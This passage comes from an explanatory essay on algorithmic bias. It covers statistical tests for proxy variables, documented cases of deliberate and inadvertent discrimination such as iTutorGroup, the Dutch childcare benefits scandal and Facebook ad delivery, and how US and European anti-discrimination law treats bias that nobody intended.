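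Scholars also disagree about whether it is wrong to use a proxy unknowingly. Prince and Schwarcz argue that laws against using a predictive attribute exist to prevent certain outcomes, and that a proxy brings those outcomes back regardless of intent. Tschantz contrasts this with the legal scholars Alexander and Cole, who hesitated to condemn a proxy that nobody had noticed. But even they thought that once a decision-maker understands why the variable works, continuing to use it is morally almost the same as choosing it deliberately. If the bank keeps its rule after an analyst has compared default rates within each group, it is at least tolerating the bias.

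### Testing a variable

The simplest test for a proxy is to predict the protected attribute from one variable and see how often the prediction is right. Some variables become informative only in combination, so an investigator can also train a model to predict the attribute from all the inputs together. Tschantz points out, for example, that the language people speak at home is a much better guide to whether they are immigrants when combined with the country they live in.

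These tests show what a decision system could work out about people. Finding out whether it relies on that information takes a comparison within groups. The usual method is to fit the model once without the protected attribute and once with it, and see how much the variable's weight changes. Without group membership, living in postcode X raises predicted default by 6 percentage points in both towns. With group membership included, the figure falls to zero in the first town and stays at 6 in the second. Statisticians call the change omitted-variable bias, and in this simple case it follows a formula:

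weight without group = weight with group + effect of group × difference in B's share between the postcodes

First town: 0.06 = 0 + 0.10 × (0.80 − 0.20)

*Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) recommends this test for insurance prices and treats a shift in the weight as direct evidence that the variable acts as a proxy.

Whether an auditor identifies a variable as a proxy can depend on which variable they start with and what else the model includes. Tschantz gives the example of two variables that are exact copies of each other. Ridge regression, a common method, gives one copy a weight of 1 when it is used alone, but gives each copy a weight of 0.5 when both are included. An auditor will therefore conclude that whichever copy they start with is a proxy for the other. Adding other variables can also change the result. If people in group B default more often only because more of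 them have irregular working hours, adding a measure of hours would remove the predictive value of both postcode and group.

All these tests require data on group membership, which lenders often lack, so they usually estimate race from surnames and addresses. Because these estimates already use the address, lenders cannot use them to test independently whether postcode is a proxy for race.

### A test from the lending industry

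*Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026) proposed a test that lenders could apply to every input. Sharma works for Upstart, which runs an AI-based lending marketplace. Upstart funded the research and has applied for patents on some of the methods.

The test looks for any value or range of a variable in which members of a group are concentrated. It flags the variable if their share there reaches a threshold T:

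T = Bπ ÷ (1 − π + Bπ)

Here π is the group's share of all the records. B, the required Bayes factor, is how many times more likely a member of the group must be than a non-member to have that value for the evidence to be strong enough. The formula lets lenders use the same standard for large and small groups. With B set at 19, the threshold is 95% for a group that makes up half the records but 37% for one that makes up 3%.

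In the example, 80% of group B and 20% of group A live in postcode X, so the Bayes factor is 4. If the lender sets the parameter B at 3, the threshold is 75%, and the test flags postcode X because group B makes up 80% of its residents. If the lender sets the parameter at 19, postcode X passes. Sharma uses both settings as illustrations and leaves the choice to the lender. He also suggests using accepted variables, such as credit scores, as reference points, which could build existing industry practice into the standard.

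Sharma's experiments give good reason to look at a variable's individual values. In one set of 10,000 artificial records, a group made up 20% of the total but was concentrated in a narrow range of a variable. At the strongest setting, the group made up 91% of the records in that range, yet the ordinary correlation between the variable and the group was only 0.02. In a public dataset of American adults, the test flagged "husband" as a proxy for being male, and China, India and Vietnam as countries of birth that were proxies for being Asian or a Pacific Islander. A standard measure of average association ranked "United States" above all three countries.

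The second part of the framework changes a flagged variable so that it reveals less. A separate model uses the other inputs to calculate a correction for each person. Sharma tried this on 2018 Californian survey data, in which people without a high-school diploma were disproportionately from the census category "some other race". Including education slightly improved predictions of who earned more than $50,000. One version of the correction cut the Bayes factor from 3.2 to 1.4 and kept about three-quarters of that improvement.

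These experiments measured accuracy and how much the variable revealed, but not whether decisions about the groups became more equal. As Sharma acknowledges, the test also examines only one variable at a time. Each of the 25 yes-or-no facts described earlier has a Bayes factor of 1.5, so each would pass at either setting, even though together they identify the group 85% of the time. Because the test does not use the outcome that the model predicts, it gives the same result in both towns. It is best suited to choosing which variables to investigate further.

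### Proxies that allow no exceptions

*On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions* (Sonna and Grastien, 2025) defines a proxy using logic instead of probability. A variable is a proxy if, in some context, its value makes the protected attribute certain. The context cannot mention the variable or the attribute, and it must not determine the attribute by itself. Living in postcode X does not make a person's group certain, because 100 of its 500 applicants belong to group A. But suppose all 100 own their homes, while some tenants elsewhere belong to A. Postcode would then be a proxy among tenants, because any tenant in postcode X would have to belong to B.

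Researchers tried the approach on a simplified version of a German credit dataset that contained no single women borrowing to buy a car. Any single applicant who wanted a car loan therefore had to be a man. The model approved one such applicant, and being single and wanting a car loan were part of a minimal set of facts that guaranteed his approval. That set could apply only to men, so they classified the decision as biased through a proxy.

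They still judge it fair, because the model would also approve a woman who was not single and who matched Yahya in age, savings and the length of her last loan. They consider these two applicants equally suitable, and the model treats them equally. They conclude that a fair decision may sometimes have to use the protected attribute or a proxy for it.

The example illustrates the method but is little guide to real lending. One single woman with a car loan would break the inference, and a large lender would almost certainly have one. Somebody also has to judge which men and women count as equally suitable, and most disagreement over fairness is about that judgment. But the framework has the advantage of explaining a particular decision, while most tests for proxies describe only averages.

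### Proxies that are also sound predictors

The two towns are extreme cases, and most useful variables fall between them. Suppose default rates in a third town are 10% for group A and 15% for group B, with 3 percentage points more for anyone in postcode X. In the bank's records, the default rate is 17% in postcode X and 11% elsewhere. Half of this 6-point gap reflects a real difference between the places, and the other half comes from group membership.

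Deleting postcode would remove information relevant to the decision along with information about group membership. Barocas and Selbst, whom Zuiderveen Borgesius quotes, argue that when relevant criteria also reveal group membership, the only way to avoid systematically disadvantaging a group is to make all decisions less accurate.

As a compromise for variables like this one, Prince and Schwarcz suggest requiring models that isolate the predictive power of the permitted variables, an approach the economists Pope and Sydnor proposed in 2011. The bank trains its model with group membership included, so that the model attributes to postcode only the 3 percentage points of risk that postcode predicts independently of group membership. The bank then scores every applicant as if they had the average group membership. Predicted risk becomes 15.5% in postcode X and 12.5% elsewhere.

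| Model in the third town | Average predicted risk, group A | Average predicted risk, group B | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Postcode only | 12.2% | 15.8% | 3.6 |
| Postcode at its within-group weight | 13.1% | 14.9% | 1.8 |
| Postcode and group membership | 10.6% | 17.4% | 6.8 |

The compromise halves the gap but makes the predictions less accurate. The rest of the gap remains because more of group B live in the place where risk really is higher. With a cut-off of 15%, the bank would still refuse everybody in postcode X.

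Better data may also reduce a model's reliance on proxies. Prince and Schwarcz consider the danger lowest when the forbidden attribute itself stands in for something that a company could measure. If irregular hours explain the defaults in group B, a bank that records hours has less reason to rely on postcode. They argue that a system is almost certain to find proxies when the forbidden attribute is predictive and no other data capture that predictive power more directly. In their clearest case, genetic risk, they expect that a model denied test results and family history would rely on television habits, spending or location instead. This argument is based on how training works, not on measurement, and it assumes that the data contain usable proxies.

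### The case against blindness

Leaving out a protected attribute can also make a model less fair, because the same fact may mean different things in different groups. Gillis and Spiess use credit scores as an example. Critics say these scores give too little weight to loans from lenders outside mainstream banking, and minority borrowers use these lenders more often. If so, the scores may understate how reliable those borrowers are.

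Suppose 100 people from each group have the same mediocre score, and 20 of those in group A would default but only 10 of those in group B. A model without data on group membership predicts a 15% default rate for all of them. With a cut-off of 12%, the bank refuses all 200. If the model could use group membership, the bank would approve the 100 people from group B.

This effect also appears in real data. Xiang cites *Algorithmic Fairness* (2018), in which Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan used nationally representative data on American college students. They found that including race in a model for choosing applicants improved the predicted grades of those admitted and could also increase the proportion who were Black.

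But including the attribute doesn't always help. In the first town, a model given group membership would predict 10% for everyone in A and 20% for everyone in B. With a cut-off of 15%, the bank would approve all of A and none of B, and the selection-rate ratio would fall from 0.25 to zero. Including group membership helps a disadvantaged group when it corrects evidence that understates their merits, but harms them when it lets the model predict more accurately that they are worse risks.

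Xiang warns that a company which adjusts for postcode, as a proxy for race, to help a racial minority will help those who live in mostly minority areas but may make things worse for those who live elsewhere. In the first town, easier terms for postcode X would help 400 people from group B and 100 from group A, but not the other 100 from B.

Measuring a behaviour directly can make both the proxy and the protected attribute unnecessary. Xiang imagines an insurer that charges more for red cars because reckless drivers tend to like them. If some Asian drivers choose red because it is lucky, the insurer overcharges them, and adding race to the model could correct the error. If the insurer could measure reckless driving directly, it would need neither the car's colour nor the driver's race.

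## How much of the known bias was put there on purpose?

The belief that most algorithmic bias is unintended rests largely on an argument about motive. Barocas and Selbst reasoned that prejudiced employers have little need to use statistics to hide their discrimination. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius share this belief but compare only accidental and deliberate discrimination by proxy. An employer can write a rule against older applicants without using a proxy, and some of the best-documented deliberate cases are of this type. Kroll and colleagues define masking, the use of algorithms to hide deliberate discrimination, but don't estimate how common it is.

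In *Proxy Discrimination After Students For Fair Admissions*, Fagan thinks deliberate discrimination is easy to disguise. A lender can ignore race itself but refuse people who attended a particular high school, using the school as a proxy. If Fagan is right, the argument from motive is much weaker.

### How someone could hide deliberate bias

In masking, a decision-maker works out who belongs to a group and then treats those people worse. Barocas, in *Data Mining and the Discourse on Discrimination*, discusses a scenario in which a company guesses people's race from the music they like and uses the guess to refuse them loans. He points out that the software is only a tool here, since conscious prejudice motivates both steps. In an example from Zuiderveen Borgesius, the American retailer Target reportedly used purchases of about 25 products to predict which customers were pregnant, so that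 it could send them advertising. An employer with a similar prediction could turn pregnant women away without asking them anything.

Orwat notes that people can deliberately introduce bias in any of the ways it arises by accident, not only through proxies. They can pick training data they know to be skewed, or variables too coarse to identify good candidates in one group. If anyone challenges them, they can truthfully reply that they used no protected attribute.

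Masking can also defeat a simple comparison of outcomes. Kroll and colleagues describe a company that invites only unqualified members of a minority to apply. The same method works at the interview stage. Suppose 100 people from group A and 100 from group B apply for a job, and 30 in each group are qualified. The employer interviews 20 from each group, choosing qualified people from A and unqualified people from B. The selection-rate ratio for interviews is 1, which shows no disparity. The employer then hires ten people from A and nobody from B, and has interview notes to justify every rejection. A model trained on those notes will predict that people from B do badly.

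An organisation might also replace a discriminatory rule with a neutral one before an inspector arrives. The cryptographic commitments that Kroll and colleagues propose would expose the switch, but not why the organisation chose the first rule.

These accounts all describe what someone could do, and none names an organisation that has done it with machine learning. The nearest real example that Kroll and colleagues cite is redlining, which New York accused Evans Bank of in 2014. There may be no named cases because masking is rare, or because it usually goes undetected.

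### Rules that named the group

The clearest case of deliberate bias involved no machine learning. iTutorGroup hired people in the United States to teach English online to students in China. In 2022, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law, sued the company, alleging that it had programmed its application software to reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. According to the EEOC (2023), the company rejected more than 200 qualified applicants because of their age.

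One applicant over 55 uncovered the rule by applying twice. The software rejected her when she gave her real date of birth, but she got an interview when she reapplied with a more recent one, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Equal Employment Opportunity Commission v. iTutorGroup, Inc*.

The company agreed in 2023 to pay $365,000 but denied wrongdoing (Claims Journal, 2023). It had already stopped hiring in the United States. A court order, still in force in August 2025, forbids it to ask applicants for their dates of birth before offering them a job. The complaint alleged only an automatic cut-off by date of birth, as the law firm Seyfarth points out, although many news reports presented this as a case about artificial intelligence.

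No court ruled on the facts, but it is hard to see how the software could have had two age limits, one for each sex, unless somebody wrote them. It never came out who did so or why. The parties had planned to examine first whether tutors counted as employees, and they settled before examining how the software had rejected candidates.

From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a risk classification model to score childcare benefit applications by how likely they were to contain errors, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021). The scores helped decide which parents a civil servant would check further. DutchNews' *Tax office algorithm led to racial profiling* (2021) reports that one input was "Dutch citizenship: yes/no", and that people without Dutch citizenship received higher risk scores. Amnesty concluded that the designers, developers or users must have assumed that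 some nationalities were more prone to fraud.

That inference is reasonable, but the evidence also allows a milder one. Equinet, the European network of equality bodies, describes the model as a self-learning algorithm. Somebody may have included nationality among many inputs, and the model may have learned in training to give foreigners higher scores. That person would still have chosen to let nationality affect parents' scores, but this takes less hostility and less thought than writing a penalty by hand, as the programmer at the British medical school did.

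Other evidence about the tax authority makes the milder reading harder to accept. An internal investigation into a separate fraud blacklist found that managers had told staff to treat nationality and appearance as signs of risk, according to WTOP's *Record fine for Dutch tax office over personal data list* (2022).

The authority also kept records of Dutch citizens' second nationalities that it should have deleted by January 2014. NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020) reported that the authority still held them for 1.4 million people in May 2018. According to the GDPR Enforcement Tracker, a database of data protection fines, the authority used this information in its automatic risk classification, and the regulator found this unnecessary. Keeping the records four years past the deadline looks like either tolerated bias or carelessness, depending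 on who knew they should have been deleted.

The Dutch government resigned over the wider benefits scandal in January 2021, and that December the regulator fined the authority €2.75 million. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, which had received several dozen complaints, later analysed all the applications from 2014 and 2018. It found that the authority selected parents of foreign descent for checks up to twice as often on average, according to NL Times' *Ethnically diverse parents targeted far more often* (2022). In May 2026 a commission urged a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because of the risk of discrimination, according to a headline on NL Times' *recipients of childcare benefits with dual nationality* page.

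The UK Home Office explicitly used nationality to screen visa applications. From 2015, its "streaming tool" rated applications green, amber or red, and officials examined the red ones more closely. Applicants whose nationality was on a higher-risk list were more likely to get a red rating. The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, a charity, challenged the tool in court with the help of the campaign group Foxglove. They argued that the tool reinforced its own results, because refusals counted against a nationality, which led to more scrutiny of its citizens and more refusals. The Home Office suspended the tool in August 2020, before the case reached a hearing, and promised a redesign without accepting the allegations.

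Officials chose to sort people by nationality and did not think it was illegal. British equality law lets ministers authorise some such distinctions in immigration decisions. Bias can be designed without malice or even secrecy. But if the campaigners were right about the feedback, part of the disadvantage was inadvertent, because a country's risk rating could keep rising without anyone intending it.

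### A lender with two kinds of bias

The Massachusetts settlement with the student lender Earnest also covered more than one kind of bias. Earnest's use of the college default rate as an input looks like carelessness or tolerated bias. But the state also objected to a deliberately written rule that automatically rejected applicants who did not have at least a green card, the permit for permanent residence.

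Whether Earnest's immigration-status rule counts as designed bias depends on what its author intended. Immigration status is not the same as race or national origin, and a lender might worry that a borrower without permanent residence will leave the country. The state's investigation uncovered both practices, and Earnest agreed to test its models and keep written fair-lending policies. Anyone counting biased systems would have to decide whether to classify Earnest's as designed, inadvertent or both.

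### Facebook advertising, with and without a choice

Facebook's advertising system produced bias both when advertisers asked for it and when they did not, which allows a direct comparison of designed and inadvertent bias.

In 2016, as Zuiderveen Borgesius recounts, journalists at ProPublica showed that advertisers on Facebook could stop Black, Hispanic and other "ethnic affinity" groups from seeing an advertisement. Facebook did not ask users their race but assigned them to these groups based on their activity, in effect selling advertisers a ready-made proxy for race. ProPublica also found companies that showed job advertisements only to people below a certain age. Advertisers who excluded a group did so deliberately, using an option Facebook had built.

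Despite the warning, Facebook still accepted housing advertisements that excluded people by race when ProPublica tried again in 2017. In March 2019, Facebook settled with the National Fair Housing Alliance, the American Civil Liberties Union and other groups, and agreed to stop advertisers of housing, jobs and credit in the United States from targeting people by age, sex or postcode.

But removing the menu could not make the audiences equal. In *Discrimination through Optimization* (2019), Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues bought advertisements for 11 types of job and gave Facebook the same target audience for each. They then looked at whom Facebook had actually reached. The most lopsided results were these:

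| Jobs advertised | Audience that Facebook reached |
|---|---|
| Lumber industry | 90% male, 72% white |
| Supermarket cashier | 85% female |
| Taxi company | 75% Black |

Facebook told advertisers the sex and region of the people it had reached, but not their race. The researchers therefore used voter records from North Carolina, which list race. They built an audience of white voters from some parts of the state and Black voters from the others, so that a person's region revealed their race. They then ran the advertisements again with the regions swapped, in case the regions themselves affected the results.

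The skew could have come from users, if men had clicked more on pictures of lumberjacks and the software had learned from those clicks. To test this, the researchers ran advertisements with pictures so transparent that people could not see them, although software could still detect them. Facebook delivered these unequally too, so its software must have been analysing the pictures and predicting who would be interested. Lambrecht and Tucker had traced their result to the higher price of reaching women, so the system could skew an audience in at least two ways without anyone requesting it.

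The figures in the table are extremes, and advertisers choose the pictures, which can carry stereotypes. Men may also be more likely than women to want or qualify for some of these jobs. To account for this, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann compared jobs that needed the same qualifications in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (2021). Facebook showed an ad for drivers at Domino's, where most drivers were men, to an audience with a higher share of men than the audience for a similar ad from Instacart, where more drivers were women.

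In June 2022 Facebook's parent company, Meta, settled a housing discrimination case with the US Department of Justice. It paid a penalty of $115,054 and agreed to change how it delivered housing advertisements. The new system, which began in January 2023, compares the people who have seen an advertisement so far with everyone eligible to see it, and adjusts delivery to make the two groups more similar. The settlement put Meta under court oversight until June 2026.

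The skewed ad delivery was probably inadvertent at first. Facebook had a commercial reason to predict who would respond to an ad, and this could skew delivery without any intent to keep women out of forestry. After the research came out in 2019, Facebook could no longer claim it didn't know.

### Why nobody can give a percentage

Measuring what share of bias is deliberate would require a list of decision systems, a bias test of each one, and evidence of what its makers intended. No such dataset exists, because companies and governments do not have to register most of their systems and rarely write down a discriminatory motive.

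Collections of known cases are a poor way to tell how much bias was intentional. Orwat's study lists at least 46 numbered examples, in fields from recruitment to policing. It links 11 of them to biased training data and 13 to online platforms, where users often rate and select one another. These categories describe causes but don't identify motives. Orwat also explains how disguised intentional discrimination could work, but he ties none of the numbered examples to it.

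The AI Incident Database, a public collection drawn mostly from news reports, comes closer to a count of intentional bias. One classification scheme applied to it, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, has a field for intent. Even a complete count from that field would show only how often reporters found signs of intent in the incidents they learned about. The count would also depend on how coders classified tolerated bias, which is neither accidental nor planned.

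Many cases count as inadvertent only because nobody has found evidence of a motive. In 2013 Latanya Sweeney showed that Google displayed advertisements hinting at an arrest record more often when people searched for African-American-sounding names. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius write that the software "presumably" learned this from users' clicks. The tutoring company Princeton Review charged between $6,600 and $8,400 for the same online service, and customers in areas with many Asian residents were 1.8 times as likely to be offered the higher prices. Zuiderveen Borgesius thinks the company probably did not mean to discriminate. Both judgements are plausible, but neither rests on evidence from inside Google or Princeton Review. Other researchers found that Google showed advertisements for highly paid jobs more often to simulated men than to simulated women. They said they could not tell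 whether Google, the advertisers or somebody else was responsible.

The number of cases that come to light also depends on how easy each kind is to find. Suppose investigators have found 100 biased systems, 5 of them designed and 95 inadvertent. The true share of designed bias would be

share = (5 ÷ d) ÷ (5 ÷ d + 95 ÷ i)

where d is the chance of discovering a designed case and i the chance of discovering an inadvertent one. Suppose i is 10%.

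| Chance of discovering a designed case | Designed cases in total | Inadvertent cases in total | True share designed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | 950 | 1% |
| 10% | 50 | 950 | 5% |
| 1% | 500 | 950 | 34% |

The first row would be realistic if most designed bias resembled iTutorGroup's rule, which one applicant exposed by changing a birth date. The last row would be realistic if most of it were masking. Nobody knows either probability, so the same 100 cases are compatible with designed bias being rare or being a third of the problem.

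iTutorGroup itself can support either side. Barocas and Selbst could say that it confirms their argument, since an employer that wanted younger tutors did not bother with a disguise. A sceptic could answer that investigators catch the employers who don't bother. Inspecting more code would not settle the matter, partly because, as Kim (2017), in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, argues, the causes of bias often lie in wider social processes and not in the code.

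The answer also depends on whether one counts systems or people. In a list of systems, iTutorGroup's rule and a health-care risk score would each count once. But the rule rejected a little over 200 people. Risk scores of the type that Obermeyer and colleagues studied cover about 200 million people a year, although only some of them are disadvantaged. A few widely used products with inadvertent bias could easily affect more people than hundreds of small employers with deliberate rules. This is probably the best reason to think that inadvertent bias does more harm overall, and it does not depend on guessing how many employers are prejudiced.

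### What organisations did once they knew

It is easier to find out what an organisation did after learning of a bias than what it wanted beforehand, because a warning often leaves a dated record. As far as anyone can tell, six well-known cases of bias began without an intention to discriminate.

| System | Response after the bias became known |
|---|---|
| Evolv's prediction of who would quit | Dropped commuting distance |
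| Similar tools from other companies | Kept commuting distance |
| Amazon's screening of job applicants | Stopped using the system |
| Boston's Street Bump app | Aimed to correct for missing reports |
| Impact Pro health-care scores | Manufacturer worked on a new target |
| Facebook's delivery of advertisements | Introduced a correction for housing in 2023 |

Four of the six organisations or groups of companies acted fairly soon. Facebook took almost four years after the 2019 study, and the companies that kept using commuting distance may or may not have known what Evolv knew. So the bias clearly continued after a warning in one case and possibly in two. Six examples are far too few to estimate a rate, and they probably make organisations look more responsive than they are. Evolv described its own good decision, but a company that suppresses an analyst's report has good reason not to disclose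 it.

The explicit rules and menus also lasted for years. The Home Office used its tool for about five years, and Facebook let advertisers exclude people by race for at least a year after ProPublica's first report. In each of these long-running cases, change came after pressure from journalists, researchers, campaigners or regulators. Whether the bias was planned or accidental made little difference to the people turned away in the meantime, though it could greatly affect their chances in court.

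## How does the law treat bias that nobody intended?

American law distinguishes *disparate treatment*, which is treating someone differently because of a protected attribute, from *disparate impact*, which is using a neutral practice that disproportionately harms a protected group without sufficient justification. The European counterparts are *direct* and *indirect discrimination*, neither of which requires a bad motive. Because disparate treatment usually requires proof of intent, unintended bias is unlawful in the United States mainly where the law recognises disparate impact. Since 2025 the federal government has been trying to narrow or abolish that rule.

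### How American courts look for intent

A decision-maker who openly uses a protected attribute commits disparate treatment even without hostility. In *City of Los Angeles v. Manhart* (1978), the Supreme Court considered a pension scheme that took about 15% more from women's pay than from men's because women live longer on average. Although the statistic was correct, the Court held that the scheme broke Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law against employment discrimination, because it treated each woman as a typical member of her sex. By the same reasoning, an employer could not defend a negative weight for women in a hiring model by showing that the weight improved the model's predictions.

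If a rule does not mention a protected attribute, a court has to ask why somebody adopted it. Three Supreme Court cases set the standard, all involving public bodies, which must obey the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection.

In *Washington v. Davis* (1976), Black applicants to the Washington, D.C., police failed a test of verbal ability about four times as often as white applicants. The Court held that unequal effects alone do not make a neutral rule unconstitutional. The claimant must also show that the rule had a discriminatory purpose.

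*Arlington Heights* (1977) set out what evidence can show a discriminatory purpose. A Chicago suburb had refused to rezone land for racially mixed, low-cost housing. The Court told judges to consider the size of the effect, the historical background, the events leading up to the decision, any departure from normal procedure, and minutes or statements from the time. The developer lost because this evidence did not prove a discriminatory purpose. If a bank's model used postcode, the equivalent evidence would include emails about why staff added it and any sign that they skipped the usual checks.

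The third case, *Feeney* (1979), matters most for tolerated bias. Massachusetts gave military veterans preference for civil service jobs, and more than 98% of its veterans were men. The legislators knew this would reduce women's chances. The Court upheld the law, holding that a discriminatory purpose means choosing a policy at least partly "because of" the harm to a group, not merely "in spite of" it. A bank that keeps postcode in its model for accuracy after an analyst's warning acts in spite of the harm. The bank's knowledge of the harm is evidence of intent but does not prove it.

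Title VII is somewhat easier on claimants than the Constitution, since they need only show that the protected attribute was one motivating factor among several. Extreme statistics can also help prove intent. In *Teamsters v. United States* (1977), only eight of a trucking company's 1,828 long-distance drivers were Black. The government also presented more than 40 specific incidents of discrimination, and the Court agreed that the company had discriminated intentionally. A rule like iTutorGroup's could produce similarly stark figures, but a model that has picked up a proxy usually produces a gap with several possible explanations.

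### Disparate impact in three steps

The doctrine of disparate impact comes from *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). The North Carolina company had employed Black workers only in its lowest-paid department. It began to require a high-school diploma for the better jobs, and on the day Title VII took effect it added standardised tests. In 1960, 34% of white men in the state had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men. White employees without diplomas who were hired before the requirement continued to do the better jobs satisfactorily.

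In Griggs v. Duke Power (1971), the Supreme Court ruled against the company even though the lower courts had found no discriminatory intent. It held that good intentions do not excuse requirements that work as "built-in headwinds" for a group and are unrelated to the job. Congress wrote this rule, known as disparate impact, into Title VII in 1991, after the Court had made such cases harder to win.

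A disparate-impact claim now has three steps. *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, and a reply from civil-rights groups, the National Women's Law Center's *OLC EEOC Opinion Explainer* (2026), describe these steps in much the same way, though they disagree about almost everything else.

Suppose 500 white and 500 Black people apply for a job, and the employer's software rejects anyone who lives more than ten miles away. It passes 300 white applicants (60%) and 150 Black applicants (30%), so the selection-rate ratio is 0.5.

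1. The applicants must show that a particular practice causes the disparity. Here it is the distance limit.
2. The employer must then show that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. It might produce records showing that people with long commutes leave sooner.
3. If it succeeds, the applicants can still win by showing that it refuses another practice that would serve it as well with less disparity. Asking people how they plan to travel might predict departures equally well and pass 300 white and 240 Black applicants, which raises the ratio to 0.8.

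The first step looks difficult when nobody outside the company knows which variables its model uses. But under Title VII, a claimant who can show that the parts of a decision process cannot be separated may challenge the whole process as one practice, and a complicated model seems a good candidate for such a challenge.

The second step may be too easy for the employer to satisfy. Barocas and Selbst argued in *Big Data's Disparate Impact* that an employer can often defend a model by showing that it predicts something relevant to the job, which is what models are trained to do. A court that accepted correlation as a justification would approve the postcode rule in both hypothetical towns described earlier, including the one where postcode predicted default only because it indicated who belonged to group B.

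Plaintiffs can also recover less through disparate impact claims. Under Title VII, victims of intentional discrimination can receive compensation for distress and sometimes punitive damages. In an impact case, the court can order back pay and make the employer change the practice, but it cannot award those damages.

### European law and motive

The EU's equality directives define direct discrimination as treating one person less favourably than another in a comparable situation on grounds such as racial origin, sex or age. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral provision, criterion or practice puts a group at a particular disadvantage, unless it pursues a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. The UK's Equality Act has similar definitions. An organisation can justify indirect discrimination, but it can justify direct discrimination only under narrow exceptions.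 Age is the main departure, since European law allows employers to justify direct discrimination on that ground.

The leading British case on motive concerned a swimming pool in Eastleigh, which the council let people of pensionable age use for free. That age was then 60 for women and 65 for men. Mr and Mrs James were both 61, so only Mr James had to pay. The council wanted to help people on low incomes and had nothing against men. In 1990 the House of Lords ruled that this was direct sex discrimination, because Mr James would have swum free if he had been a woman.

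As in *Manhart*, statistical accuracy is not a defence in Europe. In *Test-Achats* (2011), the EU's Court of Justice struck down an exemption that let insurers charge men and women different prices based on actuarial data. A Finnish tribunal applied the principle to a decision system in 2018. A credit company had refused a man a loan for an online purchase after scoring him on his sex, mother tongue, age and place of residence, without examining his own finances. He would have qualified if he had been a woman or a native Swedish speaker. The tribunal found discrimination and prohibited the practice.

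Indirect discrimination covers most of the unintended bias described in earlier sections. In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), the UK Supreme Court ruled that claimants had to prove the disadvantage but not the reason for it. Civil servants had challenged a test that they had to pass for promotion. Candidates from ethnic minorities passed at about 40% of the rate of white candidates, and nobody knew why. The ruling is valuable for anyone challenging a model that even its makers cannot fully explain.

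Secrecy can also count against an employer. In *Danfoss* (1989), women at a Danish company earned less than men on average under a pay system that nobody outside management could understand. The Court of Justice held that in such a case the employer must prove that the system does not discriminate.

The four kinds of bias fall under these rules roughly as follows.

| Kind of bias | US disparate treatment | US disparate impact | EU and UK law |
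|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit rule | Yes, whatever the motive | Rarely needed | Direct |
| Masking | Yes, if the claimant can prove the purpose | Yes, unless the organisation justifies the practice | Direct, or indirect if the purpose stays hidden |
| Tolerated bias | Usually no, because knowledge is not purpose | Yes, unless the organisation justifies the practice | Usually indirect |
| Unnoticed proxy | No | Yes, unless the organisation justifies the practice | Usually indirect |

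### Can an unintended proxy be direct discrimination?

The word "usually" in the last column is in dispute. In *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms* (2023), the legal scholars Jeremias Adams-Prassl and Aislinn Kelly-Lyth and the computer scientist Reuben Binns argue that lawyers have been too quick to treat algorithmic bias as indirect discrimination. They argue that some of it is direct discrimination under UK and EU law, even if nobody intended it.

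Their first route is through the criterion itself. In the swimming-pool case, the council's rule didn't mention sex, but it used pensionable age, which depended on sex, so using one meant using the other. A machine-learning model can learn a criterion of this kind without being given it. Reuters reported that Amazon's abandoned recruiting system marked down graduates of two women's colleges. Most women had attended neither college and were unaffected, but everyone marked down on this basis was a woman. That would make the criterion a stand-in for sex of the kind the House of Lords condemned.

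British courts also find direct discrimination when race influenced a decision, even if the decision-maker was unaware of its influence. Suppose prejudiced managers give Black employees low ratings, and a company trains a hiring model on those ratings. Race was part of the reason for the ratings, and it is arguably still part of the reason when the model rejects the next applicant.

If either argument succeeds, the organisation is not allowed to justify the practice, even by showing that the model is accurate or that fixing it would be expensive.

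The main objection is that few proxies match a protected group closely enough. The UK Supreme Court took a strict view in *Lee v Ashers Baking Company* (2018), where a bakery had refused to make a cake with a slogan supporting gay marriage. The Court found no direct discrimination on grounds of sexual orientation, partly because people of any orientation can support gay marriage. The postcode in the earlier example would also fail a test of exact correspondence, since a fifth of its residents belonged to group A. A practical objection is that if using any correlated variable counted as direct discrimination, a lender could not defend even a sound predictor.

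Direct discrimination can also be established without a close match. In *CHEZ* (2015), a Bulgarian electricity company had put meters six or seven metres up its poles in a mostly Roma district, too high for customers to read. Elsewhere it put them at 1.7 metres. The woman who complained ran a shop in the district and was not Roma herself. The Court of Justice said that this could still be direct discrimination if the company had chosen the district for reasons related to ethnic origin, and left the national court to decide whether it had. European law does not require a hostile motive, but the protected attribute must still in some sense be the reason for the treatment.

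Adams-Prassl and colleagues argue that algorithms can discriminate directly even when nobody intended it. They are probably right about women's colleges and variables like "husband", which Sharma's test flagged as a proxy for being male. Their argument is much weaker for postcodes, commuting distance and medical costs, which overlap only loosely with protected characteristics and were not chosen by a prejudiced person. Bias based on these would remain indirect discrimination, which the organisation can try to justify.

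### The federal retreat from disparate impact

On 23 April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, directing federal agencies to remove disparate impact from their guidance, regulations and enforcement. An executive order cannot amend a statute or overrule a court, so this one's effects have differed from one area of law to another.

Title VI of the Civil Rights Act forbids racial discrimination in programmes that receive federal money, which include many state benefit systems, hospitals and police forces. The Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that private individuals could not sue under Title VI's disparate impact regulations, so people depended on agencies to enforce them. On 10 December 2025 the Justice Department rescinded the disparate impact parts of its own Title VI regulations. The Constitution does not protect against unintended bias, because *Davis* and *Feeney* require a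 discriminatory purpose. People scored unfairly for benefits or bail therefore have less federal protection against unintended racial bias than rejected job applicants do.

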